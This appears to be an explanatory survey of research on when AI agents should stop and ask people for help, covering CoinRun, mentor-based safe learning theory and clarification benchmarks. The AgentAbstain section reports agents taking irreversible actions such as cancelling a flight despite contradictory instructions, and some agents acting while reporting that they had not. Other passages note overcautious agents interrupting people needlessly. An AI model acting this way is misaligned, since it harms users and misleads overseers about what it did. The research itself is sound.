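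Whether a system should wait for an answer depends on how long the answer takes and whether a mistake can be undone. A delivery robot that drives through wet concrete leaves permanent tracks, while an unnecessary detour takes only four minutes. If a reply takes five minutes, waiting would take longer than the detour, so the robot should take the detour and send the question anyway, to have the answer for the next delivery. Waiting makes more sense when every available action is hard to undo and standing still is safe.

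### Can an agent notice what its training ignored?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested ways to detect unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin once it moved. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and each time it asked for help, the expert chose one move for it. They ran each experiment on 1,000 level seeds and compared methods that asked equally often.

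Some methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next move. In one version, it asked when the probability of its most likely move was among the lowest 20% seen in training. With all five versions, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. But most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, even though that placement was what differed from training.

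Other methods used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats anything far from the centre as unusual. It barely improved on the methods that used the agent's uncertainty when it was applied to the game images, perhaps because a coin fills so few pixels. It did clearly better with the agent's internal representation of the image.

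However, asking at random did about as well as anomaly detection and significantly better than the methods that used the agent's uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early, while the expert could still lead the agent to the coin. The better detector also asked throughout the level, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin, so its advantage may have come from asking earlier rather than from recognising what was new.

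To find out how much better a system could be at asking for help, Trinh and colleagues trained two idealised ones directly on the test levels, which a real developer usually couldn't do. The table shows how often each one asked.

| What the asker received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both methods got the coin far more often than any other. With the first, the agent consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. With the second, the agent ignored the coin and asked for help near ledges, where coins often lay and the expert could guide its jump.

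This suggests that the agent did not internally represent the coin, which it had never needed to notice in training. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the original CoinRun finding that a visible coin had no discernible effect on the agent's predicted reward.

The alarm may therefore miss differences that didn't matter in training. If wet and dry surfaces never called for different routes, the delivery robot's vision network might learn to discard the difference. An alarm that used this network would treat wet concrete as an ordinary path. Giving the alarm the original camera images avoids this problem, but the CoinRun detector that used images did little better, so the alarm also has to pick out the differences that matter.

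The experiment covered one game and one training algorithm. The agent also learned nothing from the expert's help, so it would have needed the same help at the next coin.

### What theory says about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent must ask for help when it can't undo its mistakes. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding it at every step. The agent should do almost as well as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

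They assume that advice carries over between similar situations:

extra risk from using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here L is a constant. They prove that even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will in some cases almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has only a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe on average, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is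 roughly 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. It uses one of these policies to propose an action, then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor, and it also asks occasionally at random. Before taking a shortcut, a delivery robot using this algorithm would check whether anyone had approved one somewhere similar.

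The rate of asking and the gap between the agent and the mentor then both fall towards zero, but very slowly if situations have many features. With n features and T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as:

T^((4n + 1) / (4n + 2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's upper limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. An agent might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

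Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward when actions can have permanent effects. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. They judge the agent against a mentor who starts in the same place. Some earlier work judged agents only from wherever they ended up, so an agent trapped in the bad state counted as successful because it could do no better from there.

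These algorithms look for new situations but don't check whether the answer to a question would matter. They also need a distance measure that separates wet concrete from dry, and the CoinRun agent's internal representation might not have provided one.

### Saving questions for later

A robot can interrupt people less often by collecting new situations and asking about them together. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) adapts the method of Mindermann and colleagues, in which a person compares rewards by the behaviour they produce. The robot plans cautiously while it collects a batch of new environments. Once the batch is full, it picks the set of candidate rewards whose comparison would be most informative across those environments. The person chooses the best reward for each environment separately, and the robot updates its beliefs and carries them into the next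 batch.

In a simulated grid world, the original method used one environment and never fully learned the reward, although it came close after about 50 answers. The new method learned it after 30 answers with five environments per batch, and after ten answers with ten environments per batch. In another test, each new batch introduced features absent from all earlier batches, and the robot needed about 40 answers.

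This test resembles the delivery robot's move from a campus without wet concrete to one that has it. But the simulated robot had the new features on its list from the start, and a program with access to the true reward answered its questions. The robot also asked a fixed number of questions per batch, whether or not the answers could change its behaviour.

Delay can also reduce performance. If the cautious delivery robot meets wet concrete ten times before its batch is full, it loses an average of 36 points compared with knowing the answer. Liampas also warns that too much caution can cause paralysis, and calls this "blindness to success".

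### Language models that ask too little or too much

A language model may recognise that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when given the questions without that prompt, they nearly always answered. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

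The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were fairly old.

Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in newer models. They wrote 4,320 tasks in matched pairs about apartments, meetings and similar choices. In each pair, the system should act in one task and intervene in the other, by asking a question or proposing a change to the constraints. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.57% of the time. It erred on about 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, which accounted for 303 of its 321 errors, and on under 1% of the tasks where it should have intervened.

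The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the possible responses, while Su and Cardie only posed a question. On a separate set of tasks in the newer study, GPT-6-Astra handled both halves of a pair correctly 76.67% of the time under the original instructions and 98.33% of the time when the instructions specified what each response had to contain. A developer can't assume that a model's tendency to ask in one setting will carry over to another.

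Stopping to ask matters more when the model can act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One version of each task was safe to carry out, while the other contained a problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the safe tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the problematic ones. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been released.

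The models refused or asked about as often in problematic tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file (63%) as in those that only required a report (62%). In one example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of problematic runs, the agent took the critical action but responded as if it had not.

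Some tasks had problems that appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after the warning sign had appeared in its results, so a better detector alone wouldn't have prevented them.

A system could decide when to ask by separating two kinds of doubt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report how confident it is in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seems. Only the second score triggers a question. An agent unsure which of many similar shirts to buy needs to ask only if the user left out something important, such as the size. In simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, this method improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by 73% over a single confidence score.

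Training can also help. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) simulated breakfast tasks for people with unstated preferences, such as wanting dairy-free milk. Untrained language models asked too few questions and didn't follow the answers well. The researchers trained a student model using a teacher model that was given the preferences. They added a question to the training data only if it made the student more likely to predict the teacher's next action, which resembles the second condition for asking. The trained model satisfied new users' preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than the untrained one.

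### How late is too late?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points while agents worked. The table shows results from one of their three benchmarks, which tests the use of software tools. It gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the missing information arrived | What the user wanted | Which data to use |
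|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

According to the paper's abstract, information about the user's goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. The table shows a smaller drop, with the information at 30% still providing about a quarter of the benefit it had at 10%. Information about which data to use loses its value more gradually, but near the end it seems to do more harm than good. These results come from small numbers of tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

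The explanation offered is that an agent commits itself as it works:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Gulati and colleagues assume the agent can't undo these actions. For example, a CoinRun agent that asks at the far wall has already run past the coin.

They also ran 300 sessions in which agents were given incomplete instructions and could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh when the instructions were always incomplete. A clearer problem was that it asked late. On average, its first question came 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came at 50%.

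### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 real sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

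Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%). Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The counts also don't include questions it should have asked but didn't. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and Claude could perhaps have asked for some of this earlier.

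In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would add few interruptions. But Claude classified the actions and judged each one in isolation, so it could miss damage that builds up over several steps. The models in AgentAbstain were no more likely to hold back when their actions had lasting effects, so developers could build the approval step into the tools.

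Interruptions add up when one person supervises many agents. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes an October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff. Claude spent about 80% of the time in an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. One engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a cut finger.

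An agent can make its question easier to answer by stating what is at stake and what it will do if nobody replies. For example, a delivery robot that encounters wet concrete could send a picture, say that it is taking a detour that adds four minutes, and ask whether it may cross next time.
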